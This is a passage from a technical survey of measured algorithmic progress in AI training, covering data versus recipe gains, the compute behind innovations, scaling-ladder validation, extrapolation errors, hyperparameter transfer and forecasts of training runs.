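The figure of 155 is also uncertain. The text of the first version gives a gain of only about 20 times at 10^18 FLOP, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give in ten years. The difference may depend on which model is assumed to use 10^18 FLOP. With the fitted constants of the current version, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 26 times if the LSTM uses 10^18 FLOP and about 90 times if the Transformer does. A total gain of 20 times over eight years would mean a doubling every 22 months.

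Forethought notes that each level of compute has its own doubling time for efficiency. A developer who already had 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2017 could have replaced an LSTM with a Transformer and reached the same 21,400-fold gain by 2025 without using more compute. The slower rate applies to developers who stay at 10^18 FLOP.

As in the mixture-of-experts example above, growing budgets can also make a single invention look like steady progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example. Researchers usually write capability as C = A·T, where T is training compute, and calculate the quality of algorithms, A, as whatever compute doesn't explain. Suppose that the true relationship is

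C = min(A, T)·T

so that better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. If A stays at 100 while T rises from 1 to 10, capability rises from 1 to 100. The usual calculation, C/T, then shows a tenfold improvement in algorithms although nobody has invented anything.

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the essay goes too far in saying they show "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. The direction of the model's error is clear, though. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that if software gains partly depended on growing compute, forecasts based on past data overstate how much research effort would achieve with compute held fixed.

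### Old and new recipes on old and new data

A more direct test is to train old and new designs with the same compute. The September 2026 experiment on data and model design, mentioned under data filtering, did this for pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose a published training recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public collection of text. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest was UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

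They trained combinations of recipes and data at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they varied the number of parameters and kept the split between model size and data that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from the same collection. Every run used the same tokenizer, context length and batch size. They tuned the learning rate at five combinations of model size and data and used a fitted formula for the rest, except for OLMo 2, whose developers had published settings for small models.

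The experimenters scored the models on OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. The gain is the compute the 2019 version needed for a given score, divided by the compute at which the newer version first reached it. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a gain of 12.0 (1.51 times a year) and the newer recipe gave 3.7 (1.24 times a year). Together, they gave a gain of 1.57 times a year.

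| Changes included | Compute | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes counted by Gundlach and colleagues in their first version, 2017–2025 | growing to 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.5 | 7 months |
| The same changes | fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9 | 13 months |
| Scale-invariant changes only | any | 1.1 | about 6 years |
| New recipes and new data, 2019–2025 | fixed at 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 | 18 months |
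| New data only | fixed at 10^19 FLOP | 1.51 | 20 months |
| New recipes only | fixed at 10^19 FLOP | 1.24 | about 3 years |

The experiment starts after the Transformer, so its figure of 18 months is best compared with the six years for scale-invariant changes. Most of the difference comes from data, which Gundlach and colleagues leave out of their total. They allow at most a factor of 3 for data, well below the 12 measured here, but they had common web collections in mind, and the 12 comes from benchmark scores in small runs. The recipe's gain of 3.7 is closer to what they found when they compared old and new Transformers, which was 1.33 or 2.7 depending on the method.

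The gains from data and recipes don't multiply. Separately they are factors of 12.0 and 3.7, which would make 44 together, but the combined gain of 1.57 times a year over six years is only a factor of 15. With the newer data already in place, the newer recipe adds a factor of about 1.25. The experimenters describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the same difference in score can correspond to very different amounts of compute, depending on how steeply scores rise with compute.

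The experimenters give several reasons for caution:

- Benchmark scores are noisy. The GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2 at 10^19 FLOP, although it had a lower loss on held-out text.
- The choice of benchmark favours some data. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Much of its text has little to do with multiple-choice questions about ordinary English.
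- They tuned little besides the learning rate, so the gains from recipes are more uncertain than their error bars suggest. Their version of GPT-3 was sometimes unstable.
- Nearly all the data sets are selections from the same web archive. The experiment leaves out synthetic data, expert-written text and other new sources.
- It doesn't count tokenizers or changes that make a finished model cheaper to run.

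The experimenters also doubt that compute efficiency is the right measure of model research, because many changes matter mainly for keeping larger runs stable. Larger models may gain less from careful data filtering, so the ratio of about three to one in favour of data could shrink or reverse at frontier scale. The experimenters would like to see larger runs.

### Better data or larger runs

Beren Millidge had earlier argued that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is progress in data, and proposed an experiment much like this one. His main example is Qwen3, which he describes as almost identical in design to Llama 2 but far more capable. He attributes the difference to training text that resembles benchmark tasks, much of it synthetic mathematics, code and knowledge questions. He also cites spending on data, saying that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each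 had revenue of around $1 billion, which he believes came mostly from the large AI developers.

The experiment supports Millidge's ranking but tests only part of his claim, because the public collections contained little of the synthetic, task-specific data that he considers decisive. The Qwen3 example also mixes the effects of better data and more compute, because he says its data was larger as well as better, and training on more text uses more compute.

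Data and scale may explain different estimates. Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed texts, which training on exam-style questions does little to improve. The kind of data that Millidge describes can therefore explain less of their threefold rate, although their method can't separate better text from better use of text. They attributed most of the progress to data efficiency rather than parameter efficiency, but Ho now calls this weak evidence because small changes to the fit sometimes reversed the result. The estimates of 6 to 20 times a year come mostly from benchmarks, where better-targeted data helps much more.

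*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* doesn't claim that data fills the gap in its total. Commenting on a post that reproduced Millidge's essay, a co-author stressed that the paper's framework uses loss and that the relationship between loss and performance on real tasks is poorly understood.

Neither explanation accounts for the fastest estimates. Ho points out that if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, yet their designs don't look that different. Gundlach and colleagues find that efficiency improved a little over twofold a year, with most of the gain coming from the growing advantage of two changes.

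Data could contribute large efficiency gains through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so part of the gain comes from not counting that compute. Distillation also doesn't help a developer who wants to go beyond the best existing model. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

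Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote, although training compute barely grew. An old invention whose gain increases with compute can't explain this, because its gain stays the same without larger runs. Ho therefore thinks better data is the more likely cause.

Some of these gains could still depend on scale. A new method that works well only in large runs would also improve performance at constant compute, if compute is already high. Developers were also expanding reinforcement learning in this period, and that stage can grow tenfold while still adding little to total compute. Flat training compute is therefore good evidence that the progress didn't come from continued growth in the gains from older methods, but much weaker evidence that the new gains would appear in small runs.

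## The size of the runs in which past improvements were found

Gains that grow with scale are worth most to the developers with the largest training runs, but other developers may still be able to find them. Three amounts of compute are easy to confuse here:

- the discovery scale, which is the compute of the runs in which a change first showed a benefit;
- the validation scale, at which developers trusted the change enough to build it into an expensive model;
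- the payoff scale, at which the change saves the largest share of compute.

The Transformer's gain over the LSTM seems to keep growing with compute, whereas the advantage of a strict data filter shrinks as runs grow. Yet *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer with a very small run, a translation model that trained for 12 hours on eight graphics cards. A laboratory limited to small runs can therefore find an improvement even if larger laboratories get most of the benefit.

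### A catalogue of 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute went into developing 36 pretraining innovations. He chose them from the technical reports of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and of the earlier models they build on. He included an innovation only if the developers used it or named it as an inspiration. The list covers network designs, optimizers, tokenizers, data selection, scaling laws, and software that spreads a model over many chips.

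For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP and the hardware capacity used for the paper that introduced it. Total FLOP is the compute used to train all the models for that paper, including ablations. Hardware capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). The estimates for the Transformer are 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP and 85 TFLOP/s.

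Some innovations take many chips to develop but hardly any training. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among chips, doesn't change the arithmetic of training, so its developers didn't need to train a full model to check the result. But they needed about 50,000 TFLOP/s, the capacity of 50 Nvidia H100s, to test it at a realistic size. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP to develop.

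For the other 27, total FLOP grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computing speed per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. The training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, so the compute for a typical innovation shrank relative to those runs. If the trends continue to 2028, Barnett expects a median of 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s per innovation, which is 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

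Barnett then counted how many innovations would have stayed within a compute limit. About half used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half used no more hardware than eight H100s. He concludes that such limits alone would probably not slow progress dramatically.

About half of the innovations fall under the FLOP limit, but nine of those used almost no FLOP. Of the 27 that needed real training, only about ten fit. The ones that fit are also mostly old. All eight innovations from 2024 exceeded the limit, each using more than 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

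Barnett's table gives hardware for only 23 of its 36 innovations, and 14 of those 23 fit on eight H100s. Eleven innovations used more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Nine of them have no hardware figure, and the other two needed more than eight H100s. If all 13 innovations without a hardware figure also needed more than eight H100s, the share that fit would be 39%.

But these estimates measure the compute that researchers used, which may be far more than they needed. Barnett expects that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. The catalogue lists the Chinchilla rule at 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, but Porian and colleagues recovered it with about 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/300 as much, although they already knew the answer.

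### What the catalogue leaves out

Barnett's totals include only published experiments. Laboratories also run unpublished failed experiments and early trials, so his figures are a lower bound on the compute used. He suggests interviewing researchers to find out how large the unpublished part is.

The totals also leave out much of the compute used for validation. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train (using C ≈ 6ND), more than five times the catalogue's figure for the Chinchilla rule, so that figure evidently excludes the run that tested the rule at full size. Barnett acknowledges that later work at larger scale often takes much more compute than the original research.

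He also leaves out the earlier research behind each innovation, everything developed for post-training, and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

The count gives equal weight to all innovations, whatever their value. Barnett proposes that future work compare development compute with compute-equivalent gain, and the gains reported above allow a rough comparison for a few entries.

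| Innovation | Year | Compute of the published experiments (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 7.9 in small runs, probably far more in large ones |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1.44 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1.09 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 1.17 |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | 1.6 to 4 for the largest models of 2020 to 2022 |

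The Transformer, the most valuable innovation in the table, took the least compute to develop. It is also the oldest, from a time when everyone's runs were smaller, and five entries are too few to establish a pattern. Still, the table contains no evidence that larger gains take larger experiments to find.

### The dispute over the largest advances

Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago who co-authored the nanoGPT experiments with Sanderson and colleagues, claims by contrast that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". He makes this argument in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a guest essay for Epoch AI. He calls an advance compute-dependent if its benefit appears only with a lot of compute and is small or negative without it, and he estimates that such advances account for perhaps 99% of the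 cumulative gain. He infers that a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without more hardware, would be harder to achieve than it might seem.

A critic replied in the online discussion that the three largest advances Josephson names, the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention, were all developed in runs of about 10^19 FLOP. Frontier runs are tens of millions of times larger. The critic thinks the ideas probably first worked in runs 5 to 100 times smaller than the published ones, and that the published runs mainly confirmed them.

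The original Transformer results support this. Vaswani and colleagues compared their models with earlier translation systems using BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches human translations.

| System | English to German: BLEU | English to German: FLOP | English to French: BLEU | English to French: FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent mixture-of-experts model | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
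| Best earlier combination of several models | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, smaller version | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, larger version | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The smaller Transformer beat every earlier system at translating into German, with 23 times less compute than the best of them. Its training took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed could do in about an hour. That figure may be too high, because it is about 90% of the most that eight of the team's chips could do in 12 hours. Chips rarely run that close to their limit, which suggests that the figure was calculated from chip time.

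A small test can make a better architecture look like a failure if researchers look only at the scores. In "Attention Is All You Need", the smaller Transformer scored lower on English-to-French translation than every earlier system in the comparison, but it used at least 30 times less compute. The larger Transformer beat all the earlier systems.

The Transformer therefore doesn't fit Josephson's definition, because its benefit, though it grows with scale, was already large in small runs. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this, since the Transformer pulls ahead of the LSTM at around 10^13 FLOP.

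The figure for mixture-of-experts models is also roughly right. The 2017 version in the table used 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP for German and six times as much for French. But it added experts to a recurrent network, and today's versions are quite different. Barnett estimates that the published experiments for DeepSeekMoE, the 2024 design with many small experts, used 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 6,000 times as much as the German run. The critic accepts that modern versions probably took more compute to develop, but questions how much the extra refinement adds.

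The critic gives no calculation for multi-query attention, where the dispute is mostly about what to measure. When a Transformer writes text, it stores a key and a value for every earlier token in each of its parallel attention operations, called heads. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the stored data by a factor equal to the number of heads. Josephson says this helps little at small scale, because small models have plenty of memory.

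However, the benefit was visible in small models from the start. Sanderson and colleagues report that the 2019 paper that introduced the method cut the time for writing each token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, a 12-fold speedup. Training time per token (13.0 microseconds against 13.2) and translation quality hardly changed, so the compute-equivalent gain in training is about 1. The nanoGPT experiments could not have detected the real advantage because they didn't measure how fast a finished model writes text. The memory saving at large scale can also be calculated from the number of attention heads, without any large experiment.

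Sanderson and colleagues accept part of this criticism in the current version of their paper. They now define compute-dependent advances by where the main benefits appear, and write that researchers may often first identify such advances in smaller experiments. For these examples, the dispute about discovery is largely settled, but the dispute about validation is not.

Josephson's better argument, about validation, was a reply to Tom Davidson, who had objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress hasn't slowed although there are fewer frontier-scale runs worldwide. Josephson replied that "small" experiments at leading laboratories are now much larger, using dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s running at full speed for a week would do about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about 8,000 times less than the largest training runs but thousands of times more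 than the first Transformers used.

DeepSeek provides evidence for both sides. Josephson points out that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, against 31 million hours on H100s for Llama 3.1's largest model, and that the most effective ideas behind it work best at scale. Even at an H100's full speed, DeepSeek-V3's final run would have used at most about 10^25 FLOP. Barnett's estimates for DeepSeek's own five innovations add up to 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. By these estimates, the published experiments alone took at least 5% as much compute as the final run, and probably more, since no run reaches full speed. DeepSeek did not need frontier-scale experiments to develop these ideas, but it used far more than 10^19 FLOP.

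The three famous advances may also be unrepresentative, as the critic concedes. Large gains are easier to notice, so researchers are likely to find them early and in small runs. A 1.1-fold gain, about the size of several of the component changes above, is easily lost in the noise of a small experiment. The methods that leading laboratories keep secret may produce gains this small, which may be harder to predict from small runs.

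### Ideas that work only in small runs

Developers describe validating changes in a series of increasingly large tests. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said in a 2025 podcast quoted by Sanderson and colleagues that researchers look at many ideas at small scale, try the promising ones at medium scale, and take those that still work into larger experiments. He said they then add a set of changes to the final recipe together. *How do top AI labs vet architecture algorithm changes*, a forum post that draws on an interview with the researcher Sholto Douglas, similarly describes moving successful small experiments to much larger training runs. Douglas adds that good research often starts from a known problem with the models and works backwards.

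Laboratories run the later tests because many promising ideas fail them, as Alex Paino observed. Public research can't show how common this is, because laboratories rarely publish ideas they have dropped. The closest published example comes from the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which a promising change made training collapse at the larger size.

False positives in small tests can waste a lot of compute. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, of which five would work at large scale. It tests each idea with 10^20 FLOP, and 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones pass. The laboratory then needs to run a follow-up test of 10^23 FLOP on each of the 4 good ideas and 19 bad ones that passed.

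The 100 small tests take 10^22 FLOP in total, and the 23 follow-ups take 2.3 × 10^24, or 230 times as much. Bad ideas account for 83% of the follow-up compute. Running ten times as many small tests would add little compute directly but would produce ten times as many candidates to follow up. Halving the false positive rate to 10% would be much more useful, since it would cut the follow-up compute by about 41%.

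A bad idea does more damage if it also passes the follow-up test. Developers add many changes to a final recipe at once, so when a large run goes wrong, it may be hard to tell which change caused the problem. Removing changes one at a time would take several more large runs, and the component experiments above suggest that changes often interact, which makes the search harder.

The opposite error, dropping a good idea too early, uses less compute each time but is harder to detect, because nobody runs the large test that would reveal it. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho suggests that training on human feedback and reinforcement learning on reasoning would plausibly have been a waste of time with models as small as GPT-2, but probably became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. He notes that researchers could have had both ideas at small scale, and in some cases did, but had to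 scale up to see whether they worked. A laboratory that scales up only the ideas that succeed in small runs would have dropped both.

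## Predicting large runs from theory and small runs

Developers can't test every idea at full size, so they predict the result from smaller runs, sometimes with help from theory or a researcher's judgment. For a single recipe, these predictions can be very accurate. One open project forecast the loss of a 10^23 FLOP run to within 0.2% before training it. Choosing between two nearly equal recipes is harder, and so is predicting which runs will fail.

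### The ladder of runs

The usual method is a scaling ladder, a series of runs at increasing sizes:

1. Choose several model sizes, with a rule that sets the width and depth at each size, and a fixed number of training tokens per parameter.
2. Train the current recipe at every size and fit its scaling law.
3. Train the changed recipe at the same sizes, with equally careful tuning, and fit its scaling law.
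4. Extend both curves to the compute of the planned run and calculate the gain there.
5. Train both recipes at one larger size that neither fit used, and check the losses against the predictions.

Step 5 is the most expensive step and the easiest to skip. The comparison between LSTMs and Transformers omits it, and nobody can yet do it for the data-filtering crossover that Mohri and colleagues expect near 10^30 FLOP.

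Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes in unusual detail a ladder of eight sizes of mixture-of-experts model, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. The number of layers determines almost everything else about each model. The team calculates the gain from each change at several compute budgets, with C as the changed recipe's compute, to see whether the gain holds across them. Changes that pass become part of the baseline for the next test.

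One such test, on where to place the expert layers, used the four smallest sizes. Four runs of these sizes take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP at 100 tokens per parameter, the low end of the range that Microsoft AI uses for most design tests. This is roughly a thousandth of the FLOP used in the final pretraining run. Putting experts in every layer, including one shared expert, gave a gain of 1.03 in FLOP but only 0.82 in training time. This layout would have taken about 22% longer to reach the same loss, and the team kept its existing one.

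However, the final model trained on about 860 tokens per parameter, while most design tests used 100 to 200. The ladder therefore measures gains in less heavily trained models than the one Microsoft AI built, and some optimizer gains change differently with longer training than with larger models.

Microsoft AI also reports that the apparent benefits of new designs and data often diminish as compute grows. Some of this decline may come from selection rather than scale. A team that picks the best of many small results will pick some that were lucky, and these would look worse in a second test at any size.

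Smaller models can also test things that a scaling law doesn't cover. Arcee, which develops open models, released Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini as products. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), it also used them to validate the data pipeline, training recipe and infrastructure, as well as the architecture, in preparation for Trinity Large.

### How errors grow with distance

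Suppose the small runs give the right loss at some amount of compute, but the fitted exponent is a + d when the true exponent is a. After k further orders of magnitude, the true reducible loss has shrunk by a factor of 10^(k·a) and the predicted one by a factor of 10^(k·(a + d)). The prediction is therefore too low by a factor of 10^(k·d). Since the reducible loss falls only as C^(-a), the real method would need more compute to reach the predicted loss, by a factor of

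10^(k·d/a)

Overestimating the Transformer's exponent of 0.093 by 0.005 makes the predicted reducible loss about 6% too low after extrapolating over five orders of magnitude of compute. But the equivalent compute is then wrong by a factor of 10^(5 × 0.005/0.093), or about 1.9.

| Orders of magnitude beyond the data | d = 0.001 | d = 0.005 | d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.28 | 1.6 |
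| 3 | 1.08 | 1.45 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

For ranking two methods, d is the error in the difference between their exponents. Errors that change both exponents equally, such as those from an unusual choice of text, mostly cancel. This is one reason to run both methods in the same laboratory on the same data instead of comparing published exponents. Published exponents for Transformers on similar web text differ by up to 0.014, nearly three times the 0.005 in the example.

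The ranking is fairly safe when the extrapolated gain is clearly larger than the factor in the table. A mixture-of-experts gain of 5 is larger than every factor in the table. A gain of 1.3, typical of a good component change, could disappear within about two orders of magnitude if d is 0.005. For changes of this size, a developer has to confirm the result close to the final scale or accept that some choices will be wrong.

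### Tuning the small models

The formula takes d as given, but d depends heavily on how well the small models are tuned. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of a 268-million-parameter model. It chose settings such as the learning rate at random and kept the best results at each size. With 4 combinations of settings per size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the law was visible but predicted poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

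Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and 73% with the larger. Even that margin is wide, since 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 in the loss per token used here, far more than most component changes gain.

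Lourie and colleagues explain this by the number of settings that effectively matter, γ, which fell to one in their larger models. After M random tries, the expected shortfall from the best loss shrinks as M^(-2/γ). Quadrupling the number of tries halves the shortfall if four settings matter and cuts it to a sixteenth if only one does. Smaller models need more tries, but each run takes less compute. A single billion-parameter run takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million parameters.

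Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training also reduced the squared error of the prediction by 98%. How parameters are counted made little difference to the prediction, but it does affect the estimated best balance between model size and data, as the correction of Kaplan's rule showed.

### Rankings that change with scale

Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures in 2022, including Transformers, mixture-of-experts models and designs without attention, and found that the best one changed with scale. A ladder of small runs can be used to predict such reversals if the slopes differ enough. Suppose a new design needs twice the compute of the old one at the top of the ladder. If its exponent is 0.02 larger than the old design's 0.093, it catches up after another 1.4 orders of magnitude of compute. A good ladder can measure a difference of that size. If its exponent is only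 0.005 larger, the difference may be too small to measure, but the new design would need another 5.6 orders of magnitude to catch up.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute could prevent researchers from both discovering and using algorithms that help only in large runs.

An error in the irreducible loss, E, is hard to notice near the data because an opposite error in the exponent can offset it, so the fitted curve looks right. Far beyond the data, the reducible loss is small and the error in E dominates. If the reducible loss is 0.5 and E is wrong by 0.02, the equivalent compute is wrong by a factor of (1 + 0.02/0.5)^(1/0.093), or about 1.5. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law several times to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The fits agreed near the data, but their values of E varied widely.

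They then compared pre-norm and post-norm Transformers, with 128 to 512 combinations of settings at each of three sizes up to 134 million parameters. Pre-norm scaled better within this range. In extrapolations to larger sizes, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm eventually if each design was assumed to have its own irreducible loss, but pre-norm stayed ahead if the two were assumed to share one. Both assumptions led to about equally good predictions for the held-out 134-million-parameter models, so the data could not show which design would be better at larger sizes.

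Sharing E is the better assumption because the irreducible loss should depend on the text, not on where a normalization layer is placed. Lourie and colleagues also prefer pre-norm because post-norm was harder to tune. The whole comparison took about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model.

They rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have similar abilities if they trained on the same data. Their own benchmark tests fit this, but the experiments on 1.2-billion-parameter models described at the start include a counterexample, where a change to attention barely raised the loss but sharply lowered benchmark scores. So benchmarks are worth checking too. Comparing different training texts is harder still, because equal loss no longer implies equal ability. Lourie and colleagues conclude that small experiments are of limited use for predicting the effect of changing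 the data.

### Carrying settings to larger models

A large run also needs good settings of its own, and tuning them directly would take many large runs. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues proposed a theoretical solution based on maximal update parametrization, or µP. µP sets each layer's starting values and learning rate so that one update changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width.

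The argument is simplest for a hidden layer trained with Adam. Each output of the layer is a weighted sum of n inputs, where n is the width. Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, η, whatever the width, and the changes tend to point in a consistent direction, so each update changes the output by an amount proportional to η·n. If developers keep η fixed and make the model ten times wider, each update changes the output about ten times as much, and training may diverge. Making η proportional to 1/n removes this effect. Input and output layers need different rules for similar reasons.

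With these rules, the best settings should stay roughly the same as the model gets wider, so developers can tune a small model and copy the settings to a larger one. Yang and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. It did better than OpenAI's published model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining run.

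The original theory deals with width, but larger runs usually also have deeper models and longer training. Nolan Dey and colleagues, among others, have since extended the rules to depth. Johan Bjorck and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls as training gets longer, which a rule based on width alone doesn't account for. Marin, an open model project, corrects for this in its Delphi models. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the project multiplies the learning rate by (T_0/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T_0 is 2.5 billion. For the largest Delphi model, trained on 628 billion tokens, this correction alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

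Lourie and colleagues suggest that several transfer methods work reasonably well because large models are less sensitive to their hyperparameters. That makes µP less essential than its theory implies, although a learning rate that causes divergence still ruins the run.

### Forecasts published before the run

OpenAI made the best-known claim of this kind in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It fitted a power law to models trained with the same method and at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and reported that the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training set. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But it published the loss forecast after the run, used private data, and didn't disclose GPT-4's size or compute. Nobody outside the company can check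 how many forecasts it made or how it chose the curve.

Marin answers that objection by publishing its forecasts in advance. Delphi includes models trained at fixed compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 FLOP upwards, with different divisions between model size and data at each budget. One of them, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, has only about one training token per parameter. Unbalanced models like this help locate the best division for each budget. A scaling law fitted to the smaller runs predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained with 10^23 FLOP. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the run.

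A 0.2% error in loss corresponds to a larger error in compute. If the final loss was about 2.2 and the reducible part about 0.5, the error is 0.9% of the reducible loss, or about 10% of the compute with an exponent of 0.093. Over a 300-fold extrapolation, that corresponds to a d of about 0.0015. Even a forecast this accurate could therefore not reliably separate two recipes that differ by a factor of 1.1 in compute, unless their errors mostly cancelled.

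In May 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) described a second forecast. Percy Liang and the Marin team predicted a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. The aggregator that reposted his announcement reported that the run beat the forecast. A loss below the prediction is still a prediction error, and the size of that error determines how useful the scaling law is for choosing between designs.

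Predicting benchmark scores takes an extra step. Marin first predicts how much probability a model will give to the correct answers, which increases smoothly with compute, and then converts this into accuracy using a curve fitted to other developers' models. Below about 10^21 FLOP, accuracy on the harder benchmarks stays near chance, so a ladder of smaller runs would show almost no progress if accuracy were the only measure. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of benchmark tasks scaled reliably.

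Researchers are also trying to improve the formula. In the Chinchilla law, the benefit of extra text is the same for a small model as for a large one. *Predictable Scale* (2025) uses

L = E + U(N) + V(D) + H(N, D)

where H lets the effect of data depend on model size. The researchers trained about 1,000 models to find the shape of these functions, using only small runs to predict larger ones. A more flexible formula can follow real losses more closely, but it also gives a fit more ways to go wrong outside the data, which is presumably why it takes so many models to estimate.

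### Failures that appear at scale

A scaling law describes runs that finish normally and doesn't predict whether training will become unstable, but small models can help with this too. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* reproduced two known failures, runaway attention scores and drift in the output layer, by raising the learning rate in small models. The fixes that developers used in large runs also worked in the small models. In two cases, changes in the sizes of activations and gradients as models grew could be used to predict a failure before it happened.

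This lets a laboratory study known failures with little compute, but it offers less protection against a failure nobody has described. Model size alone also doesn't reliably predict failures. When Marin scaled its existing recipe to 32 billion parameters, it saw many more loss spikes than in its 8-billion-parameter run. Its earlier trials at 70 billion parameters also had fewer spikes than the 32-billion-parameter run, so a trend based on model size would not have predicted the problem.

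### Research taste

Researchers often use "research taste" to mean the ability to choose experiments worth running and to guess how they will turn out. The second ability is easier to test. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave 11 language models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with the settings, a description and excerpts of the code, and asked them to predict the rest of the run. They scored each forecast on a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 is perfect.

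| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Mostly rewards, in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Miscellaneous public runs with sparse records | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On smooth loss curves, the language models did only slightly better than a method with no knowledge of the experiment. Their advantage was larger for reinforcement learning, and about a third of that advantage came from reading the description and code. Using the description and code is closer to what people mean by taste, because it requires understanding how a design choice affects a run.

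Zhao and colleagues also trained 72 small models themselves, half with a code change that stopped updating the token embeddings from step 150 onwards. This was after the first 20% of training, so the change couldn't affect the early curves. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the better run in all 36 pairs that differed in this change, whereas picking the run that was ahead at the end of the early curves was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

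All 36 pairs test the same change, so a model could get every pair right by guessing once that freezing embeddings would hurt. On pairs that differed in how long the learning rate took to fall at the end of training, Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time.

A more practical test used ten existing groups of pretraining runs. Continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would finish best gave a final loss within 1% of the best, as a share of the range in each group. This took 33.5% to 42.6% less compute than the most compute-efficient strategy of continuing the current leaders that did equally well. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts did no better than continuing the leaders.

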